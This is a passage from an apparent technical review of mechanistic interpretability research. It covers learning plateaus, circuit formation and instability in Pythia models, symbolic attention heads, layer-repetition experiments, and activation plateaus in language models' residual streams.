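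A related study gives a formula for such a plateau. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, considered a task in which only one of $T$ tokens matters. Each token is a random vector with $d$ dimensions, and the model must apply a fixed linear map to the relevant one. Two numbers describe its progress: $w$, how much of the map it has learned, and $a$, how far the attention score of the relevant token exceeds the others. Near the start of training,

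$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+a}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad\frac{da}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

When $w$ and $a$ are both zero, $w$ has a small gradient and $a$ has none. Attention can begin to focus only after the model has learned a little about how to use the token. From then on, each process speeds up the other. The result is a tilted plateau like the one Gibson and colleagues found for induction heads, but it needs only one attention layer.

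The wait grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d\,T$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $T$ is the sequence length, so doubling the length roughly doubles the wait. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times in each sequence, attention that is still spread evenly gives it $B$ times the weight, and the wait is $B$ times shorter. Repetition across training examples also shortens the wait. If a fraction $p$ of the examples has the same relevant token, the wait is divided by $\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$. With $d=64$ and $p=0.2$, the wait is about 1.8 times shorter, even when the test does not include the repeated token.

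A two-layer transformer trained with the optimiser Adam also showed a plateau followed by a sharp drop. Doubling the length multiplied the wait before the drop by about 1.7, and doubling the dimension multiplied it by about 2.4, whereas the theory predicts 2 and 1.4. The theory thus identifies the properties of the data that affect the wait, but its exponents do not hold for this transformer.

Repetition had the same effect with the biographies. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then took longer to learn about the rare ones. Zucchet and colleagues got the best results by changing the mix of people during training. The learning curve is therefore not a fixed property of the model, since it depends partly on how often the training text repeats itself.

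### Circuits that form gradually or keep changing

Some circuits develop without a sharp change. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for the parts of language models that represent semantic roles, meaning who does what to whom. They found that 28 nodes accounted for 89–92% of the effect their method attributed to model parts. These circuits formed gradually, with no phase transition. Models of different sizes shared 24–51% of the components, though the larger models connected them differently. A compact circuit can therefore develop gradually, so finding one in a finished model does not show how suddenly it arose.

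A circuit may also keep changing after the behaviour has settled. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found this in the Pythia models, where the circuits for four tasks could change in both size and parts while the algorithm stayed the same.

Yao and colleagues studied one of these tasks, making a verb agree with its subject (as in "The keys to the cabinet are"), at the level of single neurons. They used Pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m with different random seeds. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the test pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median for the smaller models was 96.9%, and Pythia-1b had reached 99%.

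The scoring rule explains part of this contrast. A pair counts only if the model chooses the right verb for both "key" and "keys". At step 512, the models always preferred the singular, so they got half the sentences right but almost none of the pairs. Still, they had to learn to use the subject's number at some point in those 1,500 steps, and by the end the right verb was typically about 28 times as probable as the wrong one.

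Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by importance. They then counted how many they had to ablate to remove half of the model's preference for the right verb, and how many they had to swap between "key" and "keys" sentences to move that preference halfway to its opposite. In most runs the number fell after the behaviour had settled, although not steadily. In Pythia-1b it was about 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The set of neurons was fairly constant, with 18 of the 21 from step 18,000 still in it at the end of training.

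The attention heads that carried the subject's number to the verb changed more. In Pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer did this at first. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and many of the same neurons now acted through it. None of the models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

This resembles the clean-up phase of grokking, except that accuracy was slightly lower at the end, at 94.8% for Pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues suspect that the early, diffuse circuit helps the later one form, but they have not tested this.

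### The same change in other runs

Repeated training runs are needed to tell whether the timing of a change was an accident. Nine of the ten Pythia-410m seeds come from a set of repeated runs by van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that models acquire most linguistic knowledge between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. Barez and colleagues add that abilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs and that internal representations developed similarly, although some runs differed substantially.

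Seeds 3 and 4 were two such exceptions, with loss that rose sharply late in training and worse test results afterwards. Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed for agreement rose again at the same points, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Instability during training can thus reorganise a circuit that had seemed settled.

Models learn verb agreement at a consistent point in training, whereas *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports clustered results for addition, with some seeds learning it much better than others. Agreement is common in ordinary text, so every run gets plenty of practice at it. When a model can easily fail to learn a skill, the result of one run does not reliably predict the result of another.

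### A measure of complexity near the current weights

Most of the methods above need a behaviour or a circuit to look for. The local learning coefficient does not. It measures how much one can change a model's weights without making its loss much worse. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of a minimum, then for small $\varepsilon$

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

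apart from logarithmic factors, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

With a single weight $u$ and a loss of $u^2$, the allowed range has width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With a loss of $u^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda=1/4$. Two independent weights with a loss of $u^2+v^2$ give $\lambda=1$, and a weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing. The coefficient is roughly half the number of weights that matter, with flat directions counting for less. Two models can have the same loss but different coefficients if one solves the task more simply.

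Researchers cannot measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so they estimate the coefficient by moving the weights at random near their current values. The mathematical definition applies at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one, so for most checkpoints the estimate is best treated as an empirical measurement.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the local learning coefficient during the training of small transformers. Barez and colleagues report that changes in the coefficient coincided with identifiable events in the models' development, such as the specialisation of attention heads. George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and others computed a version of the coefficient for each head of a two-layer attention-only model. The values for different kinds of heads diverged during training. Heads with high values tended to memorise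 common sequences of tokens, while heads with low values tended to follow simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

The researchers did not have to specify the kinds of heads in advance, and the method helped them find a circuit for common sequences that nobody had described before. But a change in the coefficient does not show which ability is forming, or whether the model's behaviour will change. The version for single heads also takes a lot of compute, and researchers have so far shown it only in toy models.

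### Forecasting a change before it happens

Like progress measures, nearly all of these signals were found by looking back at a finished run, and Barez and colleagues make the same point about the local learning coefficient. Someone who already knows when grammar appeared can search many internal quantities and will probably find one that changed earlier. Such evidence can support an account of how a circuit formed, but it doesn't show how often the signal appears without a new ability following, which anyone using it as a warning would need to know.

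Interventions on training avoid part of this problem. Penalizing syntactic attention and transplanting attention patterns both changed what the model learned or how fast it learned, so these experiments show more than that two changes happened at the same time. But the researchers chose what to alter after seeing a normal run, and they did not predict when a change would occur in a model that had not yet been trained.

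A few studies do make forecasts. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and colleagues (2024) that fine-tunes small models on a task, which brings out the ability in models otherwise too weak to show it. How weak a model can be and still show the ability depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and the method uses this relation to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability. Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. Both methods extrapolate from models' behaviour, not from a circuit that is starting to form.

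The repeated Pythia runs would allow a fairer test of internal signals. One could choose a signal and an alarm level on some seeds, then check whether it gives warning on the others. The signal would have to predict better than a very simple method, which is to use the timing from another run. All ten seeds of Pythia-410m learned verb agreement between steps 512 and 2,000, so the timing in one run predicts the others fairly well without examining the model's internals. An internal signal would be useful where that method fails, on abilities whose timing varies between seeds or in a model unlike any earlier one.

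## Tests of rule-like circuits in the intermediate layers of trained models

The word lists "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words, but both follow the pattern ABBA. A layer that represents this pattern as a rule should be in much the same state after either list, and in a different state after "cat dog cat dog". The model should also depend on that state, so removing it should make the model fail to complete new ABBA lists, and replacing it with the state for ABAB should make the model complete them as ABAB lists.

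Passing only one of these tests is weak evidence that a model uses a pattern. The model may represent the pattern without using it, and an ablation may break the model for an unrelated reason, such as damage to its representation of every word.

### Four stages of processing

The usual reason for looking in the middle of the network is a broader map of what layers do. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted or swapped whole layers of language models and proposed that all of them work in four stages:

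1. Detokenization joins the pieces of split words.
2. Feature engineering builds up features of each token from its context.
3. Prediction ensembling turns these features into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening removes features that only add noise to the prediction.

A rule about the prompt would most naturally form in the second stage. In that stage, the model makes little progress towards predicting the next token, but researchers can read more from its internal activity and patching has larger effects. The more recent *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports the position of the first stage. It used causal interventions and found that detokenization takes place mainly in the early layers of every architecture it tested. But this map of stages describes whole layers, and the features that build up in the second stage could all be richer descriptions of particular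 words rather than abstract rules.

### One pattern in two vocabularies

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for rules in this region, mainly in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. They first scored how attention heads work together. They recorded the size of every head's output at each token the model generated while answering ten questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They then measured how well the activity of a pair of heads at one token predicted the pair's activity at the next.

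Such a prediction can be split into parts. Suppose that one head alone provides 0.3 bits of information about some target, another provides 0.5 bits, and the two together provide 0.9. Under the convention that Zhang and colleagues used, the smaller figure, 0.3, counts as information the heads share. The second head has a further 0.2 of its own, and the remaining 0.4 is available only to someone who observes both. A head's composition score measures joint information that is still joint at the next token, averaged over all the head's pairings. Its preservation score does the same for shared information. The difference,

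$$S_{\text{orient}}=S_{\text{comp}}-S_{\text{pres}},$$

is positive for heads that mainly combine information and negative for heads that mainly preserve it.

In Qwen3-8B-Base, combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and preserving heads were more common near the first and last layers. This is indirect evidence, because the scores depend only on how much a head wrote, not on what it wrote.

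The experiment with two vocabularies does examine content. Each prompt contained two complete lists with the same pattern, then the first three words of a new one. The six patterns were AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. For every layer, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the pattern from what the layer added to the residual stream at the last position, $\Delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. They trained it on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it could not succeed by recognising words. Accuracy was highest for middle layers, where a probe for the last visible word did worse.

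Two further measurements pointed to a similar region. The internal states varied along fewer dimensions there while the model solved mathematics problems. The states for the two vocabularies also had higher centred kernel alignment there, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of states matches the pattern within another.

These results are weaker than they look. The three visible words of the new list narrow the six possible patterns to two. After "cat dog dog", for example, only ABBA and ABBB remain. A probe that detected only repetition within those three words could therefore reach 50%, compared with 17% for guessing among all six patterns. Only accuracy above 50% would show that the layer had also used the earlier lists. The alignment test mixed patterns of three and four words, so some of the agreement between vocabularies may reflect length. The word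 probe read only what each layer added, so the word's identity could still have been in the stream from an earlier layer.

Like the logit lens, even a perfect probe would show only what the stream contains, not whether the output depends on it. Barez and colleagues also urge caution about inferences from the mere presence of information in a network.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also intervened, either by skipping one layer at a time or by subtracting its contribution from the input of a single later layer. They then measured how much the later layer's own contribution changed. Removing middle layers caused the largest changes. In another model, Gemma3-12B-IT, they ablated heads in three orders and tracked accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell most when they removed the combining heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the preserving heads first.

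That ordering is good evidence that the score picks out heads that matter for mathematics problems. The ablation did not test the completion of ABBA lists, so it does not connect the ABBA state to that task. The result could also be due to the layers the heads are in. If middle layers matter more for any reason, ablating heads by a ranking that favours those layers will do more damage than ablating heads at random.

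The region's location also varied between models. It was fairly early in Qwen3-4B and spread over a wide range of layers in Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, combining and preserving heads alternated, and in Gemma3-12B the profile was broad and noisy. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as the same pattern because the strongest signals lie away from the outermost layers, but most layers in a 36-layer network meet that condition. They also acknowledge that their interventions do not identify the heads' algorithm.

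### Three kinds of head

An explicit algorithm comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1 70B two examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, made of random tokens such as "iac ilege iac", and then the first two tokens of a third example. The model completed 95% of these prompts correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to three kinds of attention head:

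- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last token of each example with the two before it and record its role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, use these roles to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

After two ABA examples and the tokens "ks ixe", the predicted role is A, so the answer is "ks".

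To separate a token's role from its identity, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which an example ends with the same token but that token has a different role. In "ptest yi ptest" the last token repeats the first, and in "yi ptest ptest" it repeats the second. Since the token at the end is identical, patching a head's output there can change the answer only by way of what the head has gathered from the earlier tokens. They scored each patch by

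$$s=\big(z'_{\text{new}}-z'_{\text{old}}\big)-\big(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are logits before and after the patch, "old" is the correct answer to the original prompt, and "new" is the answer expected if the patch transfers the role. If the old answer leads by 4 before the patch and by 3 after it, the score is 1, although the model still gives the old answer. A positive score for one head therefore means that the head contributes to the choice, not that it decides it.

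Patching affected the answer in early layers at the last token of each example, and in intermediate layers at the position where the model makes its prediction. When the patch kept the rule but swapped the tokens in the unfinished example, the effect appeared in later layers. The attention patterns also matched the account. At the end of an example, for instance, the abstraction heads attended to the first token under ABA and to the second under ABB.

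As Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, a control that Zhang and colleagues' ablations lacked, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same effect. So the result depends on these particular heads and not just on their depth.

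Symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the induction heads found in small models. Across heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the usual induction score, but 0.82 with the score for function-vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt found most important for few-shot tasks. The outputs of the first two kinds of head grouped mainly by role but also contained traces of the particular tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

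The patching scores come from only 20 prompts, all of which the model answered correctly. Yang and colleagues later extended the work to 13 models and to analogies between letter strings and between words. They found clear evidence in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but the results for GPT-2 were ambiguous. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces the same three stages in three model families. Patching activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%, a much larger effect than a shift in logits that leaves the answer unchanged.

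### Swapping the rule

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a stricter test on 12-layer transformers that they trained from scratch on ABA and ABB. They averaged the state at the last token of the example over many ABA prompts, and again over many ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Calling the averages $\hat e_{A}$ and $\hat e_{B}$, they then changed the state $z$ on a new ABA prompt to

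$$z-\hat e_{A}+\hat e_{B}$$

and counted how often the model's answer became exactly what ABB would require. This flip rate is a better test than a probe because it requires later layers to use the state, and a better test than ablation because random damage would seldom produce the other rule's answer.

The flip rate rose with the number of different tokens in the training data, from 0% with 50 tokens to 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. The models trained on 100 different tokens still completed new sequences correctly, so a model can do well on unseen examples without a state that passes this test.

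Li and Webb produced the same separation by giving some tokens a fixed role during training, so that one token was always A and another was always B. When every token had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, while accuracy on similar prompts stayed near its maximum. They then tested models with the roles reversed. Models with a large vocabulary passed, but those with a small vocabulary and fully fixed roles failed, as one would expect if they had learned associations between tokens and roles.

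With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued long after the model had mastered the task. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this change, as it would have in the networks that switched between the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

The trained models reproduced only part of the circuit that Yang and colleagues had described. Three heads near the start of the network behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but there were no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, later layers rotated the representations of the two query tokens according to the rule, until the correct one lay where the output matrix could read it. Networks with no attention at all also reached a flip rate of 100%. The swap can therefore show that a model uses an abstract state, but not which circuit computes it. It also changed every layer at once, so it can't show which layer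 holds the rule.

### Conflicting evidence about location

Some researchers have tried to locate reasoning in a model by sending the residual stream through the same block of layers twice in a row, without changing any weights. David Ng, who publishes as dnhkng, describes in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* how repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B produced the top model on a public leaderboard. Panuganti (2026) writes in *CircuitProbe* that Ng and a related project reported improvements of 5–16% on standard benchmarks.

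Ng ran the same search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Repeating the best single block, layers 24 to 34, raised the mathematics score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating layers near the input or output did not improve the scores. But the search used only 16 mathematics questions and 16 questions about emotions, and with so many blocks to compare, some will do well by luck. On larger sets of 120 and 139 questions, the best of the efficient blocks, layers 26 to 33, raised the mathematics score by only 0.03 and the emotion score by 0.10. Repeating layer 33 alone gave more than 90% of the gain in the emotion score, which does not fit well with Ng's view that the useful unit is a group of layers carrying out a complete operation.

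Ng separately compared the model's states for English and Chinese versions of two texts. From about layer 10 to layer 50, a text and its translation had more similar states than two different texts in the same language. This resembles the test with two vocabularies, but with only four texts it is more an illustration than a result.

Panuganti's *CircuitProbe* predicts that the important blocks in nine models lie outside the middle, with one in the first 10–25% of layers and another in the last 5–15%. It locates them by applying a formula to the models' activity and taking the higher of two ratings. One rating is for blocks where the change from layer to layer settles down after an unstable start, and the other is for blocks with unusually large changes. The first rating favours early layers, and the largest changes in these models came just before the output, so it is not surprising that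 the formula found one early and one late block in every model.

Panuganti checked the predictions against actual repetition in three models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, repeating a three-layer block starting at layer 2 raised a reasoning score from 29.4% to 70.6%. The next best block started at layer 17, in the middle of the network, and raised the score by 29.4 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best block started at layer 3, but the published predictions start the early block at layer 6. The reasoning scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that the test had 17 questions, each worth 5.9 points. The gain reported for both blocks in the third model, Phi-4, was only 5.9 points.

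On a broader test of 250 questions, repetition raised the scores of four models with up to 3 billion parameters by 0.4 to 10 points, and lowered the scores of two models with about 7 billion by 1.6 and 5.6 points. Ng found gains in models with 27 and 72 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the pattern. Ng and Panuganti also repeated different parts of the network, and Panuganti did not test models between 20 and 32 billion parameters.

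In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) propose a third division. They assign factual recall in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly to layers 0–6 and reasoning to layers 17–27, with a mixture in between. Ablating the parts they had linked to recall lowered accuracy on recall questions by about 15%, and ablating the parts they had linked to reasoning lowered accuracy on reasoning questions by about 14%. Each ablation hardly affected the other ability.

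With 30 questions of each type, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five answers. When Fartale and colleagues repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, only layers 1, 2 and 18 were consistently specialised for reasoning. Two of these are near the input, which does not fit the summary. The types of question may also differ in whether the model retrieves the answer from its weights or reads it from the prompt. One recall question asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so the prompt already contains the answer.

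Differences between models explain only part of the conflict. Panuganti studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as did Fartale and colleagues. Repeating a block that starts at layer 3 improved the model's mathematics, yet this block lies among the layers that Fartale and colleagues assign to recall. *CircuitProbe* and Zhang and colleagues both cover versions of Qwen3-8B, but *CircuitProbe* predicts blocks at layers 8–10 and 33–35, while Zhang and colleagues emphasise the middle layers.

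Repeating a layer works only if the layer can make good use of input that resembles its own output. Ng uses this to explain why repeating the outer layers fails. Those layers convert between words and the model's internal format, so a second pass gives them input in the wrong form. A layer can therefore be essential for reasoning even if repeating it fails. Conversely, repeating an early layer may help because it gives a small model a cleaner representation of the words, which would benefit every later computation.

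The word "reasoning" also covers different tasks. Yang and colleagues describe at least three steps in completing an ABA pattern, spread over early, intermediate and later layers. Someone looking for "the reasoning layers" could place them at any of these depths, depending on which step the test disturbed. For this task, the best-supported claim about the intermediate layers is that heads there use roles from earlier layers to predict the next role. None of the experiments shows that rules in general are located there.

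### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit that explains a behaviour should ideally reappear when the inputs change slightly. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target, ten more tokens and then the first five again, so the model had to produce the target. The rule stayed the same throughout, but the tokens came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a mixed control.

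The circuits were extracted with ACDC, an automated method that goes through the connections between a model's parts and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Three extractions for each of the five conditions gave 15 circuits per model. The overlap between two circuits was measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

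| Model | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of rare-token circuits on common tokens | Accuracy of common-token circuits on rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

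Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. However, the gap was tiny compared with the differences between repeated extractions from the same band. In the largest model, two circuits of equal size from one band would share only about 56% of their connections. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

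The differences also had little to do with function. Connections found for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialisation". They attribute the uneven transfer in the last two columns to circuit size, since the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

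To check that their method could detect separate components, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and the other that it should use a memorised association. The method detected the separation in the six models where direct ablations had confirmed separate components for the two rules. Verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying. However, the tests examined connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so they could have missed specialisation among features inside a head.

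The wording of a prompt may matter more than the frequency of its tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a study by Franco and colleagues (2026) of indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John at the shop. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that the circuits fell into families according to features of the prompt's template, such as the order of the names. A head could have the same general role in two families but carry different internal signals in each. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so the families could be separate mechanisms or further cases of phantom specialisation.

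The circuit found also depends on the search method and its settings. Moving ACDC's threshold by one step changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three, but hardly affected how well connections transferred between bands. Gradient-based methods, which estimate the importance of each connection without ablating it, chose connections that overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60. In the larger models, circuits from one of these methods recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC circuits of matched size.

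A circuit can also appear more accurate than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected head, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues removed whole heads in their ablations, so these results too are evidence about heads and not about the connections between them.

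### When other parts compensate

When other heads take over the work of an ablated one, Bayat Makou and colleagues call it the Hydra effect, following McGrath and colleagues (2023). Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's lead, and a backup head adds 2 more than usual once the first is ablated. The lead then falls by only 1, so the first head seems a third as important as it was in the normal run. Researchers saw backup heads of this kind when they mapped GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. In Llama-2 7B, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found several parallel routes that wrote the same answer to the residual stream during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text.

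Removing many heads at once, as Yang and colleagues did, leaves fewer backup heads to take over. It also moves the model further from its normal state, which makes the control with other heads from the same layers especially important. Swapping a rule avoids much of this problem because the heads keep working and only the information they receive changes.

Redundancy of this kind also explains some of the unstable results from automated searches. If either of two routes is enough, ACDC can drop one of them, and a small difference in the inputs may determine which. Anyone comparing circuits from two checkpoints, or from before and after fine-tuning, would therefore need to extract the circuit several times from each model. The circuits would have to differ more between the two models than between extractions from the same model. Even then, running each circuit on the other model's task would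 test for a changed mechanism better than counting shared connections.

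## Sudden shifts inside a trained model

A trained model's weights stay fixed while it processes a text, but its output can change abruptly from one layer to the next, as the text gets longer, or when a researcher adds a small vector to the residual stream.

Some of this abruptness comes from converting logits to probabilities, which has the same effect across layers as across training steps. If B and C are the only candidates, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of B, the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to C's. If the log-odds rise from −4 to +4 in equal steps over 32 layers, the probability of B rises from 2% to 98%, with nearly half of that increase in the middle eight layers. To find a real internal jump, one has to look at the log-odds or the residual stream itself.

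### From reading the prompt to forming the prediction

A model may change suddenly at the depth where it stops processing the prompt and starts forming its prediction. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for such a shift in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used calendar arithmetic prompts, such as "Four months from March is", with 144 combinations of month and interval. When only the logits of the twelve months were compared, the models got 95%, 85% and 70% right.

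To change the input from March to June, Haim and McNamee averaged the residual stream at each month's token over many prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at the "March" token. To change the prediction, they did the same at the last token, but grouped the prompts by the model's answer. They then measured how far the logits moved from the old answer towards the new one.

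Changing the input worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the prediction mainly in the last third. Changing the interval instead of the month had the same effect in the early layers, so the result was not merely due to months being both inputs and answers.

The simplest explanation is that information moves between positions. An edit at "March" can affect the answer only until later attention heads have copied the relevant information from that token. If so, the switch between the two interventions marks roughly where the copying ends. Haim and McNamee call the transition sharp, but they did not identify the heads responsible. Their curves average over many prompts, so they cannot show whether the switch takes one layer or several in any single prompt.

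They also measured the geometry of the stream on Wikipedia passages, partly with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Variance spread evenly over ten directions gives a ratio of 10, but if one direction has 90% of it and the other nine share the rest, the ratio is only 1.2. At the full stop that ended every passage, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then settled. Its main change therefore came before the switch between interventions.

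The angles between vectors fitted the switch better. In early layers, the angle between the vectors of two different tokens near the ends of passages was unrelated to the difference between their predictions, but in late layers the two were correlated. Giving the last token's vector the direction typical of another answer also changed the prediction in late layers. Changing only the vector's length had no effect at any depth, partly because these models rescale the residual stream before any component reads it, including the final one that produces the prediction.

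*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* divides the layers of eight models into three phases, while Haim and McNamee describe two. The boundaries between phases depend on the measure used, so they are better evidence that the kind of processing changes than that it changes suddenly at one layer.

### Activation plateaus

Clearer evidence of an internal jump comes from moving the residual stream in small steps. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded their vectors $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer. They then inserted mixtures of the two into the run on the first prompt and measured

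$$d(\alpha)=\big\lVert F(A)-F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\rVert,$$

where $F$ gives the stream after the last layer and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". As $\alpha$ increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the corresponding areas of the residual stream stable regions. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions followed a similar curve, so the softmax did not create this jump, although it did create the one in the 32-layer example.

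Plateaus, and the abrupt jumps between them, develop gradually during training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The jump became steeper as training went on and was steeper in larger models. Two-dimensional maps of the residual stream in OLMo-7B show a smooth blend at the start of training and distinct regions later, some of which may have split in two.

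Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, because similar prompts such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave an almost straight line. Their larger sample allows a simpler explanation, that the regions correspond to different final tokens. The pairs with the gentlest curves ended in the same token, and the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different ones. After only one layer, the stream may still represent little more than that token.

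The jump comes mainly from the MLP layers. In GPT-2 Large, holding the MLP outputs constant along the path between two prompts removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant makes little difference. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the MLP layers, because only the last token's vector varies and attention also reads the earlier tokens, which stay fixed.

Each layer sharpens the boundary slightly, and the effects multiply, so no single layer creates it. Suppose each of 30 layers stretches small differences by 20% at the boundary and shrinks them by 10% on the plateaus. After all 30 layers, a small difference at the boundary has grown about 240 times larger, while one on a plateau has shrunk to about 4% of its size. An abrupt response can therefore come from many layers that each have a mild effect, which makes it hard to describe as a circuit of a few parts.

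### Why a model might resist small pushes

Plateaus could protect a model from the interference that superposition causes. A model that responded to real features but not to small mixed signals would make fewer errors. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models. One was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had found Gemma to be an exception to their pattern.

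They rotated the stream towards a chosen direction, such as the one from masculine to feminine wording, until the output changed by more than a set amount. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions. Let $u$ and $v$ be the pushes along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push that breaks the plateau alone. The boundary roughly followed

$$u^p+v^p=1 .$$

If $p=2$, a mixture of two directions works as well as either one alone, so the directions have no special status. If $p$ is larger, a mixture needs a stronger push. The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts and 2.02 for random directions.

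The difference was consistent but small. By this formula, an even mixture needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large, which is about 5% more at $p=2.3$. The true value of $p$ for features may be higher, since in a toy model with known features it was 3 to 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the test directions moved away from those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also accept that plateaus may reflect a general robustness to noise rather than error correction.

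In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue that the layers draw vectors into separate basins. They found that two vectors from real text usually had a barrier between them, where the layers push neighbouring vectors apart. Artificial vectors with similar statistics generally shared one basin.

They used this to explain steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change behaviour. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally answers "Why is the sky blue?". It refused after a single push at the first token of its reply that was strong enough to reach the basin typical of refusals. The stream's vectors at later tokens then fell into the same basin without further pushes. This is not very surprising, because the model was by then continuing a text that began as a refusal.

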